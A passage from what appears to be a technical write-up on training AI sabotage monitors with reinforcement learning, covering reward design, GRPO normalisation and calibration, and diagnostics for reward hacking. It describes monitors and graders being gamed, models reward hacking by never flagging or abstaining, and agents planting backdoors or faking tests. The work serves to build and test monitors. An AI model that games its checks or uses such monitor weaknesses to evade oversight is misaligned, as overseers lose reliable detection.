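Multiplying the reward for the verdict by the reward for the reasoning also makes the reasoning harder to learn. Zhang and colleagues show that the model then learns about its explanations only from rollouts with correct judgements. A monitor that flags one attack in ten would learn nothing about evidence from about nine in ten rollouts on attacks. Zhang and colleagues therefore rewarded the two skills separately. The model judged every image, then saw each faulty image a second time and was rewarded only for locating the fault. ViVerBench scores rose from 0.661 to 0.668 for one model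 and from 0.671 to 0.680 for the other.

A developer could likewise train the monitor to find known attacks as a separate task, but this should not be its only training. A monitor trained only on attacks would have no reason to conclude that an agent did nothing wrong. Similarly, AgenTracer always had an error to find during training, because its data consisted of about 2,500 failed runs, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026).

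Wang, Wang and colleagues used a compromise in which a correct verdict earns 1 plus a bonus for a sound critique, and a wrong verdict earns 0. With no reward for critiques, the average over seven benchmarks was 61.6%. When sound critiques earned the bonus even after wrong verdicts, the average was 62.8%. With the bonus restricted to correct verdicts, the seven scores average 63.4%, although the paper reports 64.8%. On these figures, rewarding critiques helped somewhat, and restricting the bonus to correct verdicts made only a small difference.

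Giving a reasoning bonus only when the suspicion score is above a threshold can damage the score's calibration. Suppose a monitor earns a bonus of 0.5 for citing an attack correctly, but only if its score is above 0.5. A trajectory with a 40% chance of being sabotaged should score 0.4. Raising the score just above 0.5 lowers the expected Brier reward by 0.01 but raises the expected bonus by up to 0.2. A developer who needs calibrated probabilities should therefore add the reasoning term without such a condition, although the experiments don't settle which version works best.

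### Good reasoning about a benign trajectory

A single command can be enough to show that an agent sabotaged its task. But a benign 40-step trajectory has no harmful step to cite, so a complete argument for the agent's innocence would have to cover all 40 steps.

The simplest solution is to reward only the score. Zhang and colleagues require an explanation only when the model judges an image faulty. Similarly, *VeriLogic* (2026) requires a valid proof only when the model claims that a statement follows from the premises. If the model claims that it doesn't follow, the lack of a proof doesn't show that the claim is correct, so the reward compares the claim with the label instead.

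Leaving the reasoning term out of the reward does less harm on benign trajectories than on sabotage trajectories. A monitor that invents an accusation usually also gives a higher score, which the Brier reward already penalises when the trajectory is benign. When the trajectory contains sabotage, the higher score can earn full reward even though the accusation is invented.

Some penalty for invented evidence may still help. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) tested how well models mark false passages in text. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.13 out of 1 on texts with no false passages, because it often marked sound ones. With reasoning, it averaged 0.67. Its score on texts with false passages also rose, from 0.28 to 0.39, so the improvement did not come simply from marking less.

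Penalizing false citations makes each citation a second verdict with its own probability threshold. Suppose a correct citation earns 0.5 on an attack and any citation loses 0.5 on a benign trajectory. Even a monitor that is certain which step to cite should then cite it only if sabotage is more than 50% likely. Lowering that threshold to 1/21 requires reducing the penalty to 0.025. Alternatively, the developer can have the monitor name the most suspicious step in every trajectory, with no penalty on benign ones, and use only the score to indicate how likely sabotage is.

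Rewarding an empty report on benign work, as Scout's reward does for correct runs, brings a different risk, which is that the monitor may learn to submit empty reports on attacks too. An empty report is easy to write and always right on benign work, while full marks on an attack require an exact finding. In the related task of locating false passages, *SOPO* (2026) reports that an earlier system that used overlap with the correct passages directly as its reward needed a correction for class imbalance.

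When a benign trajectory looks suspicious, the reward can be more informative if it also checks the evidence the monitor cites. For example, if the user asked for an administrator role, the reward can check that the monitor cites both the command that created the role and the message that requested it. This teaches the monitor to look for permission before it flags the agent's actions, but someone has to record the innocent explanation when preparing the data.

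### Graders that reward persuasive writing

A model that grades reasoning can mistake confident writing for evidence, and reinforcement learning will teach the monitor to use phrases that raise its scores. Giving the grader the right answer makes it harder to mislead. Wang, Wang and colleagues used 49 human-labeled critiques to test whether models could tell sound critiques from flawed ones. The models first judged the critiques without help, then compared them with the main points of a human critique.

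| Grader | Without human critique | With its main points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

The sample is small, but the gains are large. Wang, Liu and colleagues also got almost identical rationale-consistency scores when two different models did the matching. The measurement therefore doesn't depend much on the grader, but the grader might still become unreliable while another model trains against it.

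A learned grader may become less reliable during training. To reduce the need for human critiques, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a model called MetaRM to predict the reward for reasoning. When they kept MetaRM fixed, its accuracy gradually declined as the judge's critiques changed. Updating it at each step on the critiques that had human references kept its accuracy high.

When a program checks the monitor's citation, the monitor has less opportunity to earn reward through persuasion, but it can still guess. With 40 steps, a random citation is right one time in 40, compared with one in two for a random verdict. If only four commands look risky, a guess among them is right one time in four. Requiring the monitor to name the right aim as well makes guessing harder, especially when the data covers many aims, such as the 73 in STRIDE. Other exploits, such as longer reports or unusual formats,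 need separate tests.

### Whether the rewarded reasoning drives the score

A monitor might base its score on a superficial cue, then search for a harmful command and write a convincing explanation. The monitor would earn the evidence reward even though the explanation had no influence on the score. For instance, with matched training data, it could recognise attacks by the argument name "cmd" and still cite the right step.

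Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested how often a model's answer depends on the reasoning before it. They cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and made the model answer immediately. If $p_k$ is the probability it then gives to its original answer, and $p_T$ the probability after the full reasoning, causal importance is

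$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. A value near 0 means that the model would have given much the same answer without its reasoning. The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether another model can recover the answer from the reasoning alone. It compares that model's answer with the one it gives when it also has the question.

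The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 reasoning tasks with a reward for correct answers only. The reasoning's causal importance fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning gave similar accuracy, so the reasoning apparently no longer contributed to the answers.

Two remedies worked in these experiments. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to 0, SFT on 64 worked examples before reinforcement learning raised causal importance to about 0.4 and sufficiency to about 0.65. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy, and rewarding one measure generally improved the other.

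A developer could cut off a monitor's reasoning before it mentions step 23 and check whether the score is already 0.9. Rewarding causal importance is riskier. The measure averages over the whole text, so a monitor would get a higher reward for delaying its conclusion until the last sentence and a lower one for recognising an obvious attack at once. Sufficiency is a safer target, because a reviewer also needs an explanation that supports the score.

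If the reward grades only the explanation at the end of a monitor's output, the hidden reasoning before it can change or disappear without any loss of reward. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training against a judge that saw only the final response. When the reward also favoured the shortest hidden reasoning, the average length of that reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved.

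A correct citation is still useful, because a reviewer who opens step 23 will find the backdoor whatever led the monitor to its score. But the citation doesn't prove that the monitor will recognise the next attack for the same reason.

### The cost of labelling reasons

Reference reasons take more work to produce than yes-or-no labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that even the best models they tested recovered only about 40% of the human reasons, and they concluded that models cannot yet reliably replace human annotators.

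Training with MetaRM came close to the results of using human critiques for all the data, so it reduced the need for them. Wang, Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which rewarded critiques only where they had a human reference and used the verdict alone elsewhere. The resulting judge did worse than one trained with no reward for critiques. They attribute this to conflicting reward signals. A developer who has evidence labels for only some attacks should therefore compare this mixed reward with a plain score reward before relying on it.

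Shao and colleagues also automated the labels. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several analyses, and the meta-verifier checked the problems reported in them. A proof received the lowest score in any analysis if enough analyses with that score passed the check. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof counted as correct. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This process replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the team reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks.

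This process is more dangerous for sabotage because labelling models share blind spots. The models could instead propose evidence for trajectories that researchers already know to be sabotage.

Labels for those trajectories take comparatively little work to produce. The instructions give the aim, and a pipeline that writes synthetic attacks can record the harmful step as it creates it. But the trajectory may contain other misconduct. An agent told to plant a backdoor might also fake a test result, and a monitor that cited the fake would earn no evidence credit. A person should review some of the citations that don't match the recorded step and add the valid ones to the accepted set.

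## How the training algorithm alters the reward

A monitor may not learn to give honest scores even if they earn the highest average reward. The update depends on advantages, which GRPO scales by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. This division does little harm on mathematics problems, but on trajectories that could be either sabotage or benign, it can cancel the extra penalty for missing an attack and push suspicion scores towards 0 or 1.

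### From rewards to advantages

Suppose a monitor reads a sabotage trajectory four times and scores it 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The Brier rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.36 and −0.81, with a mean of about −0.32 and a standard deviation of about 0.31. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) compares four ways to turn such rewards into advantages.

| Algorithm | Advantage of rollout $i$ | In the example |
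|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $\dfrac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)+\epsilon}$ | 0.98, 0.73, −0.14, −1.58 |
| GRPO without the division | $r_i - \text{mean}(r)$ | 0.31, 0.23, −0.04, −0.49 |
| RLOO | $r_i - \text{mean of the other rewards}$ | 0.41, 0.30, −0.06, −0.66 |
| PPO | $r_i - V(s_i)$ | depends on $V$ |

The $\epsilon$ in the first row is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) compares each rollout with the others in its group. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second model, $V$, to predict the reward, which takes more compute. GRPO without the division gives the RLOO advantages multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, here three-quarters, so both update the monitor in the same direction.

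If the developer multiplies every reward by 20 because missing an attack is so harmful, the advantages before division by the standard deviation become 6.15, 4.55, −0.85 and −9.85. The GRPO advantages, which are divided by it, stay at 0.98, 0.73, −0.14 and −1.58 because the standard deviation is also 20 times larger.

### Overconfident scores

Bereket and Leskovec used the logarithmic reward to test all four algorithms on predicting yes-or-no outcomes that are partly random. Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own random chance of a "yes". The model was only a table of preferences, used to pick one of 99 probabilities for each category. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, estimated the chance that reducing a particular gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The outcomes came from real experiments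 with CRISPR, a gene-editing technique.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, synthetic | AUROC, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR | AUROC, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the synthetic data, GRPO gave the lowest available probability to every category with a true rate below 0.5 and the highest to every category with a true rate above 0.5. This also explains the lower AUROC, since the model no longer ranked categories on the same side of 0.5. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was about the same for all four algorithms, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice the problem. Clipping did not cause these extreme probabilities, since much tighter clipping hardly changed the synthetic results.

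GRPO's validation reward began to fall early, but the researchers evaluated the model at the same late step as the others. Its CRISPR figure therefore measures the model at that step, not the best model GRPO produced during training.

To explain the bias, they approximate the average advantage that GRPO gives to a score $q$ when the true probability is $p$:

$$p\,\frac{R(q,1)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1+\epsilon} + (1-p)\,\frac{R(q,0)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0+\epsilon}.$$

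Here $R(q,1)$ is the reward if the answer is yes, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards in that case. The terms with 0 are the same quantities for a no. Without the divisors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$, the expression would be the true advantage. The divisors differ whenever the rollouts lean toward yes or toward no, and they reduce the penalty for being confidently wrong.

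Suppose a monitor scores 20 trajectories that look alike, one of which is sabotage. The calibrated score for each is 0.05, and the rollouts already cluster there. Under the Brier reward, raising the score by 0.01 gains about 0.019 on the attack and loses about 0.001 on each of the 19 benign trajectories, so the score stays where it is. Dividing by the spread of the rewards removes this difference in size. The attack then pushes the score up only as strongly as each benign trajectory pushes it down, and the score falls towards 0. At a threshold of 1/21, a score of 0.05 would have flagged all 20 trajectories.

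The same calculation works for any smooth proper scoring rule. An honest score earns the most only if the reward's rates of change on the two labels are in the ratio $(1-q)$ to $q$, and the division removes that ratio once the scores cluster. Concentrating the rule's weight around 1/21 would therefore not protect a monitor from this bias.

Bereket and Leskovec found the same overestimated advantages when they repeated the calculation with a Brier reward, but they didn't train a model with it. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used either a Brier or a logarithmic reward to train GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search the news and forecast events. With both rewards, the division steadily worsened the forecasts' Brier and logarithmic scores while accuracy stayed about the same. It mainly harmed calibration and had little effect on the model's ability to tell likely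 events from unlikely ones. The forecasts became too extreme, though the team shows that with more than two outcomes the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

### How the price of a missed attack disappears

Ye and colleagues also derive the probability that GRPO effectively aims for in very large groups. With two labels, it is

$$\tilde p = \frac{p/(\sigma_1+\epsilon)}{p/(\sigma_1+\epsilon) + (1-p)/(\sigma_0+\epsilon)}.$$

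A weight of 20 on sabotage multiplies both the first term's numerator and $\sigma_1$ by 20, so the weight cancels out, apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$. This happens because all the rollouts in a group share one trajectory and one label, so a class weight scales every reward in the group equally, and dividing by the group's spread removes it.

The cancellation is easiest to see for a monitor that gives only a verdict. Let $C$ be the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong verdict, and $s$ the share of rollouts that are right. The mean is $sC$ above the lower reward and the standard deviation is $C\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, so

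$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{(1-s)\,C}{C\sqrt{s(1-s)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}.$$

The advantages do not depend on the penalty $C$. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the same advantages for rewards of 0 and 1, and *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that they hold for any reward with two values. The update is therefore the same whether the penalty for a missed attack is 1, 20 or 1,000.

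Suppose ten trajectories look alike and one of them is sabotage. The monitor has four rollouts on each trajectory, and two of the four flag it. The penalty is 20 for a missed attack and 1 for a false alarm. With these penalties and a 10% chance of sabotage, the monitor should flag all ten. The table gives the advantage of a rollout that flags.

| | On the attack | On each benign trajectory | Sum over all ten |
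|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +10 | −0.5 | +5.5 |
| With the division | +1 | −1 | −8 |

With the division, the monitor learns to stop flagging these trajectories. Changing the label from sabotage to benign flips the sign of every advantage in a group but not its size, so the more common label determines what the monitor learns. The learned threshold therefore goes back from 1/21 to 1/2, whatever the group size.

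This consequence for monitors follows from the definitions, not from an experiment. The closest published test is in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which trains models to abstain from questions when their confidence is below a stated target. The reward's scale depends on the target, so a higher target should lead to more abstention. When the researchers added division by the spread, the abstention curves for different targets nearly overlapped. *Plan-R1* (2025), on motion planning for self-driving cars, similarly warns that this division can distort training when the scale of a reward encodes priorities.

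The division does less harm in mathematics because each problem has one right answer. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, for rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO maximizes an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. Answering a given problem correctly every time maximizes any such function. In monitoring, however, similar trajectories can have different labels. A monitor that can't tell them apart has to trade errors on one against errors on the other, and the function affects which trade-off is best.

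For large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the function as $2\arcsin\sqrt{s}$, which gives extra weight to progress on the hardest and easiest cases. Raising the catch rate by one percentage point counts about five times as much for an attack that the monitor catches 1% of the time as for one it catches half the time. This weighting would help with subtle attacks but, like DISCO's difficulty weight, it also strengthens the effect of wrong labels.

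### Getting the costs back

The simplest remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) analyses a similar choice, in which a model can bluff for a reward $b$ or attempt a refutation that earns $r$ if it is valid. If the refutation is valid with probability $p$, subtracting only the mean gives an average push towards bluffing proportional to $b - pr$. Training therefore favours bluffing on average only when $p < b/r$, which is the threshold implied by the rewards, whatever the group size.

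Developers could instead keep the division and apply the class weight to the advantages afterwards, or they could show attacks to the monitor more often. The second method increases the number of attack groups without changing the size of their rewards. Either method restores the threshold for a verdict, but neither prevents overconfident scores. The values in the table are calculated from the formulas, with a ratio of 20 to 1 for the verdicts.

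| Training method | Threshold for a verdict | Suspicion scores once they cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the reward, then division | 1/2 | Pushed to 0 or 1, split at 1/2 |
| Division, then a weight of 20 on attacks | 1/21 | Pushed to 0 or 1, split at 1/21 |
| Attacks sampled 20 times as often, then division | 1/21 | Pushed to 0 or 1, split at 1/21 |
| No division, weight in the reward | 1/21 | Stable, but too high as probabilities |
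| No division, no weight | 1/2 | Calibrated |

A monitor that outputs probabilities should therefore use the last method, and the severity of each type of error should affect only the threshold chosen after training. The direct supervised loss that Antunes and colleagues use also avoids the division, because it involves no groups.

Dropping the division does not seem to reduce accuracy much. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. A variant without the division or the usual adjustment for length reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO, a gap no larger than the difference between the runs. Removing the division in the abstention experiment also had no consistent effect on the model's ability to answer.

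There is still a case for some scaling. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by each group's standard deviation as a way to adapt the step size to each prompt. It also tests subtracting each group's own mean but dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch. Every group then has the same divisor, so the ratio between the rewards for attacks and benign trajectories stays the same. This may suit a developer who wants to preserve that ratio while keeping the updates at a stable size.

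A change to the reward can also survive division by the group's standard deviation if it alters the relative spacing of the reward levels, and not only their scale. In Deng and colleagues' experiment with Arbiter, the penalty for accepting a faulty program moved one of three reward levels relative to the other two. Suppose one rollout rejects a faulty program with proof and earns 1, one rejects it without proof and earns 0.05, and two accept it. If accepting earns 0, the rejection without proof gets an advantage of −0.50. If accepting earns −0.5, it gets +0.06.

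*VIEScore2* (2026) varied the reward for a model that marks the faulty regions of an image. The reward was an F-score with a parameter $\beta$ that sets how much recall counts compared with precision. Raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 2 under GRPO increased recall from 45% to 70% and reduced precision from 45% to 33%. Changing $\beta$ has this effect because an output that marks several regions can both miss faults and raise false alarms. A monitor that marks individual steps could use the same reward, but the method doesn't work for a monitor that gives one verdict on a whole trajectory, since every wrong rollout in a group then makes the same kind of error.

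Switching scoring rules has a much weaker effect. In the four-rollout example, the logarithmic reward gives advantages of 0.96, 0.66, 0.00 and −1.63, close to those under Brier.

### Groups with little to compare

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is 0, even without the division by the standard deviation. If a monitor catches a certain attack 5% of the time, only about 19% of groups of four will contain both right and wrong verdicts, compared with about 56% of groups of 16. Larger groups are therefore most useful for attacks that the monitor nearly always misses.

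When the rewards are almost equal, the division has the opposite effect. Suppose four rollouts score an attack 0.90, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.91. GRPO gives the first two an advantage of −1 and the last two +1, the same as if the scores had been 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.005. The monitor is therefore trained at full strength on a difference that no reviewer would care about. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in groups of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference.

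Subtracting the group's mean can also cause a problem, because a bad rollout gets a positive advantage if the others are worse. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in verifiers based on Qwen3-8B, which rated two candidate solutions to a coding or mathematics problem. A verifier earned 1 or 0.5 for rating the correct solution higher, −1 for a tie or for rating the incorrect one slightly higher, and −2 for rating the incorrect one much higher. If four rollouts earn −1, −2, −2 and −2, the mean is −1.75, and the first gets an advantage of +0.75 before any division, even though it failed. In one early training batch, 18% of the rollouts were failures with a positive advantage.

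CoRPO replaces the mean with

$$b = \max(R_{\min},\ \text{mean}(r)),$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest reward that counts as correct, here 0. The four advantages become −1, −2, −2 and −2. Once the verifier is usually right, the mean rises above 0 and the method works like ordinary GRPO. The table gives the average accuracy over 16 outputs per problem.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
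| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the kind of problem it trained on and slightly better on the other kind, though the gain was only 0.2 points after training on mathematics. Garg and colleagues interpret this pattern as less overfitting, but differences this small need repeated runs to confirm.

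CoRPO's fixed baseline could help a verdict monitor that almost never flags. If all four rollouts miss an attack, CoRPO gives each a negative advantage, which makes the "benign" verdict less likely. Since there are only two verdicts, flagging becomes more likely.

CoRPO is less suitable for suspicion scores. Garg and colleagues intend it for uncalibrated rewards on tasks with an objective standard of correctness. Suspicion scores have no obvious cut-off between right and wrong. If a trajectory has a 5% chance of being sabotage, 0.05 is the right score even when the label turns out to be sabotage. When four rollouts score an attack 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, a monitor should learn to prefer 0.4 to 0.1, so ordinary GRPO correctly reinforces the 0.4 score.

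### How added rewards compete

Many monitor rewards are sums, such as a score reward plus a bonus for citing the right step. After the algorithm subtracts the group mean, each term contributes in proportion to its weight times how much it varies within the group. A term that is the same for every rollout therefore contributes nothing, however large its weight, and a term with a small weight can determine the whole update if no other term varies. For example, if Scout's rollouts differ only in the verdict term, standard GRPO gives the same advantages whether that term's weight is 0.3 or 1, because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

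The division also lets a bonus that the monitor can earn only on attacks distort the suspicion score. Suppose a trajectory has a 50% chance of being sabotage, and the monitor gives it scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 in four rollouts. If it is sabotage, a correct citation earns the bonus, which is 0.5.

| Rollout | Score | Correct citation | Brier reward (advantage) | Plus citation bonus (advantage) |
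|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | Yes | −0.16 (+1.00) | 0.34 (+1.30) |
| B | 0.6 | No | −0.16 (+1.00) | −0.16 (−0.56) |
| C | 0.4 | Yes | −0.36 (−1.00) | 0.14 (+0.56) |
| D | 0.4 | No | −0.36 (−1.00) | −0.36 (−1.30) |

Without the bonus, the two higher scores have an average advantage of +1 if the trajectory is sabotage and −1 if it is benign, so the two cases cancel and the monitor's score stays at 0.5. With the bonus, the average is still −1 if the trajectory is benign but only +0.37 if it is sabotage, because the citations now account for most of the spread in rewards. The score therefore falls under GRPO, even though the evidence reward would leave the best score unchanged under the plain average. Not dividing by the standard deviation restores the balance, with average advantages of +0.1 for sabotage and −0.1 for benign trajectories.

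*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing each reward term by its own spread, then applying the developer's weights, adding the terms together, and dividing the total by one standard deviation for the whole batch. In the example, the score term would again give the two higher scores on sabotage an average of +1, and the citations would add or subtract 0.5. But GDPO still divides the score term separately in every group, so it would not fix the overconfidence and would still cancel class weights inside the reward.

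Dividing each reward separately also preserves differences that a sum can hide. For example, a monitor might earn 1 for flagging an attack and 1 for citing the right step. If two of three rollouts flag the attack but cite the wrong step, and the third cites the right step but doesn't flag, all three total 1. GRPO then gives no training signal, while GDPO compares the flags and the citations separately. With equal weights, the two comparisons can still cancel when they are added, so the developer has to decide which matters more.

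Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right format. Over five runs, training with GDPO typically reached higher values of both rewards than training with GRPO. When GRPO was used without dividing by the standard deviation, the model matched GDPO's gains in correctness but failed to learn the format. A developer who drops this division should therefore track each reward term separately during training, especially if outputs with no readable score earn a penalty.

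Weights alone may not balance the reward terms when one is much easier to obtain than another. Liu and colleagues found that models often optimized for the easier reward even when its weight was lower. Giving the easier reward only when the harder one had passed a threshold worked better in their experiments. Similarly, a developer could reward a verdict monitor for a short or well-formatted report only if the verdict is right. For a monitor that outputs probabilities, the developer would have to base the condition on something other than the suspicion score, such as the citation, to keep the score calibrated.

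## How monitors exploit their reward, and how to test for it

Even when the training algorithm leaves the incentives intact, a monitor may find a way to earn its reward without judging what the agent did. This is called reward hacking. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a definition from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues, which compares the proxy reward a developer trains on with the true reward the developer cares about. Let $J(\pi)$ and $J^*(\pi)$ be the average proxy and true rewards of a model $\pi$. The proxy is hackable if there are two models with

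$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi').$$

Training on the proxy would then favour $\pi'$, the worse model. The definition doesn't cover how likely training is to find such a model, so a developer has to measure that.

### Six degenerate strategies

| What the monitor does | Flaw in the reward | Measurement that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Never flags | Sabotage is rare and only correct verdicts count, or catching an attack is much harder than clearing benign work | TPR at a fixed FPR |
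| Always flags | False alarms cost too little, or the training data has no benign work | FPR on benign trajectories |
| Gives every trajectory the same middling score | The reward measures calibration but not whether scores separate the classes | AUROC |
| Gives no readable score | A missing score costs less than a wrong one | Share of outputs without a score, by class |
| Writes long or formulaic reasoning | The grader favours length or stock phrases | Human grades on a sample of the reasoning |
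| Reads traces of how the dataset was made | The traces predict the label as well as the agent's conduct does | Scores on copies with the trace removed or swapped |

A monitor can learn never to flag even when the classes are balanced. In *VULPO*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find security flaws in code, using pairs of vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. When they used GRPO with a reward for naming the right type of flaw, the model learned to call everything safe. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the model names the right type in a share $m$ of the flaws it detects. If a function has a probability $p$ of being vulnerable, reporting a flaw earns $2pm-1$ on average and calling the function safe earns $1-2p$. Reporting therefore has the higher average reward only when $p > 1/(1+m)$. DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that Li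 and colleagues tested, named the right type in 34.5% of the flaws it detected, which would put the threshold at 74%.

A monitor that always predicts the majority class may have high accuracy and average reward, but its TPR at a fixed FPR is low. *Learning Representations of Social Media Users* (2018), which predicts mental health conditions, notes that such a model has an expected AUROC of 0.5 and a TPR of 0 at an FPR of 10%.

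The same reward can favour both flagging every solution and flagging none. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) scores possible locations of the first error in a set of solutions without using human labels. In early experiments, the score favoured two useless answers, one placing the error at the first step of every solution and the other finding no errors. The researchers had to add a correction that limited both.

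A monitor that gives every case the same middling score is harder to notice because that score can be perfectly calibrated. At a base rate of 1%, for example, always reporting 0.01 is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier penalty of only 0.0099. The developer should therefore compare a monitor's penalty with $B(1-B)$, the penalty for always reporting the base rate $B$. In this example, a monitor with a penalty of 0.005 has cut that baseline penalty by about half.

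A model can also achieve excellent calibration by abstaining. Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic reward on a toy task in which a model chose an option and stated its confidence. The model soon began choosing an invalid option with a confidence of 0 nearly every time, so its calibration error was 0.00 and its accuracy was 0%. With the Brier version of the reward, its accuracy was 34.4% and its calibration error was 0.02.

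The Brier version is safe only if the Brier penalty isn't weighted too heavily. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* shows that the reward becomes hackable when the penalty's weight $k$ is above 1. An honest answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p - kp(1-p)$ on average, which is negative when $p < 1-1/k$, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. With $k=2$, a monitor asked to name the harmful step would earn more by naming an obviously innocent one with zero confidence whenever its best guess was less than 50% likely to be right. It would do this only on hard attacks, so the developer needs to check for it separately on easy and hard cases.

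### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, measured what happens when a reward ignores whether a model answers. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question and told it to end each response with its answer. The proxy reward was

$$r = 1.0\,c + 0.7\,l + 0.3\,w,$$

where $c$, $l$ and $w$ count citations, legal jargon and words. Each count is measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and limited to between −3 and 3. The researchers also recorded a true reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, but did not train on it.

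| On 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a readable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The smoothed proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training. Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is optimal under any reward of this kind if the model can write equally long and lawyerly text with or without an answer.

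The experiment doesn't show that the model learned to prefer abstaining. Responses could be at most 256 tokens long, but the reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit. By the end of training, responses reached the limit, so the final answer may have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with a higher limit. They used only one random seed, and the higher accuracy after training is based on about 35 answers.

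Tracking the true reward would also have been a poor way to detect the problem. It averaged 0.10 on the test questions before training, because the model was right on 50% and wrong on 40%, and it fell only to about 0.03 afterwards, even though the model had almost stopped answering. Sahoo and Shenk propose adding the true reward to the proxy as one remedy, but this would give the model little reason to answer, because at 55.6% accuracy an answer earns only 0.11 on average. They also suggest penalizing the model directly for giving no answer, capping the length reward, and putting the answer first, but they did not test any of these.

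A bonus for detailed reports can have the same effect as training a monitor on style alone if the penalty for a missing score is too small. A monitor that reasons before it scores needs an output limit long enough for it to reach the score, and a reward that doesn't favor longer output.

### Watching the scores during training

The first test is to plot the suspicion scores of held-out sabotage and benign trajectories separately at regular intervals during training. If the monitor is learning to detect sabotage, the two distributions move apart. If it is learning to flag nothing, both move towards 0, and if it is learning to flag everything, both move towards 1. The developer should also track output length and the share of outputs without a readable score.

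The training reward can't replace these plots. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised a flawed verifier's acceptance rate on test answers from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five random seeds gave the same pattern, and each run sampled only 320 responses. Accuracy may have fallen so fast because 56.2% of the answers already exploited the verifier before GRPO began.

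A flaw in the reward may do no harm if the model never produces the outputs that would exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used a judge built to accept any answer written without the required box. A model that had learned to write such answers during SFT began exploiting the judge at step 150. A model without that preparation produced only five such answers in 76,800 samples and never exploited the flaw. Before training a monitor, a developer can sample its outputs, look for habits that the reward would wrongly favour, and measure how often they appear. Subtracting this starting rate from the rate measured later separates exploitation from errors the monitor already made.

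The diagnostics also must be independent of the reward. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect lawyerly but empty responses, but it depended mostly on length, which the proxy also rewarded. The score rose to 0.98 out of 1 for nearly every response and no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### How many benign trajectories a low FPR requires

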